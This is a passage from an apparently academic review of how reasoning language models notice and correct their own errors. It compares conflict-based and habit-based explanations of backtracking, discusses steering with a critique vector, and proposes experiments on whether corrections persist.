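Harder arithmetic problems could help separate competition between answers from error detection. Suppose the text states that 47 × 86 = 4,035. The product must end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, so a model could recognise the error without knowing that the right answer is 4,042. If the text stated 4,032 instead, the last digit would not reveal the error, and the model would need to work out more of the correct answer. A model that corrected 4,035 with no internal support for 4,042 would be detecting an error without a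 competing answer. If corrections occurred only when 4,042 was already active, competition would be the better explanation.

People can notice errors through competition between responses or by checking an answer against a rule. The conflict account attributes the error-related negativity to such competition, but someone checking a friend's arithmetic can use a rule about last digits without having prepared an answer. The inserted-error experiments are more like checking a friend's arithmetic, because the model didn't choose the wrong number and may treat it as text to assess. A better parallel to a human slip would be an error that the model generated itself when the correct token was a close second in probability.

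Much of the evidence fits the explanation that models write "wait" out of habit. Some features promote the word and seem to have no other role, and models often write it after settling on an answer. The R1 models learned from another model's written reasoning, so they could have picked up its phrases without whatever caused that model to write them. They would then be like a pupil who has learned to write "check" after every sum. The habit can still be useful, because checking sometimes finds a mistake, but it would occur just as often after correct sums as after wrong ones.

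A habit of writing "wait" can't alone explain why Qwen3-4B so often reached the right answer after an inserted error, since the word doesn't contain the right number. The habit could explain why the model rechecks its work, with ordinary arithmetic then producing the correction. A verbal habit also can't explain the reversals in Huginn, which happen before the model writes anything. Huginn provides the best evidence that competition between answers is involved, because two answers lead in turn and plausible alternatives delay the decision. But it is a single model with an unusual design, and Cui and Ye tested it only on short multiple-choice questions.

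A combination of habit and fresh calculation is the simplest explanation for most of the results on reasoning models that write in words. No experiment has yet shown that how strongly two answers compete determines whether such a model backtracks.

### Reading, control and persistence

Changing a model's activations along the critique vector changes how well the model finds errors, so some later process must take that direction as input. This is good evidence that the vector passes part of the reading test. To pass fully, the direction would also have to measure conflict. Whether it does depends on what sets its value, which is still unknown.

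Models respond strongly to warnings given as text. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), the prompt contained rules for responding to a stated estimate of whether the solution was on track. Depending on the condition, the share of continuations containing words such as "wait" or "mistake" ranged from 3.8% to 46.7% in a Qwen model and from 17.3% to 92.3% in a Llama model. A manual check confirmed that 94% of the matches were real attempts at correction or recalculation. According to the same paper, however, the models failed to monitor themselves.

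For control, a model correcting itself should give more weight to the question and less to the faulty text. Steering with the critique vector plausibly causes this shift, since it makes the model more likely to recover from an inserted error. Without steering, control looks unreliable. The models in AhaPro often failed to revise after writing that a clue didn't fit, and the cue to reconsider made right answers wrong at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones.

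The clearest advantage of written reasoning over a single token is that it persists. A written rejection of the first answer remains available at every later step, but so does the first answer. Deleting the first answer isn't a complete solution, because Beresnev and colleagues found that a model can repeat a mistake once the failed attempt is gone. They instead replaced the attempt with a short note about why it failed.

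The late clusters of backtracks in Rezazadeh and Davoodi's traces are evidence against a lasting adjustment, at least in attempts that end in a wrong answer. According to the theory, each backtrack should strengthen control and make further conflict less likely, but in those traces another backtrack often follows. Correct traces, with a few early repairs and little backtracking near the end, fit the theory better, but they would look the same if the problem was easier.

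Researchers could test what makes a correction persist by editing a trace just after the model successfully corrects itself. They would remove the sentence rejecting the old answer in one version and a neutral sentence of the same length in another. If the model returned to the old answer more often in the first version, the written rejection had been helping to prevent that. If it didn't return in either, they could leave the text alone and replace the cached activations at the correction with those from a run that never contained the error. If the model then returned to the old answer, that would mean the correction had lasted in the activations as well as in the text.
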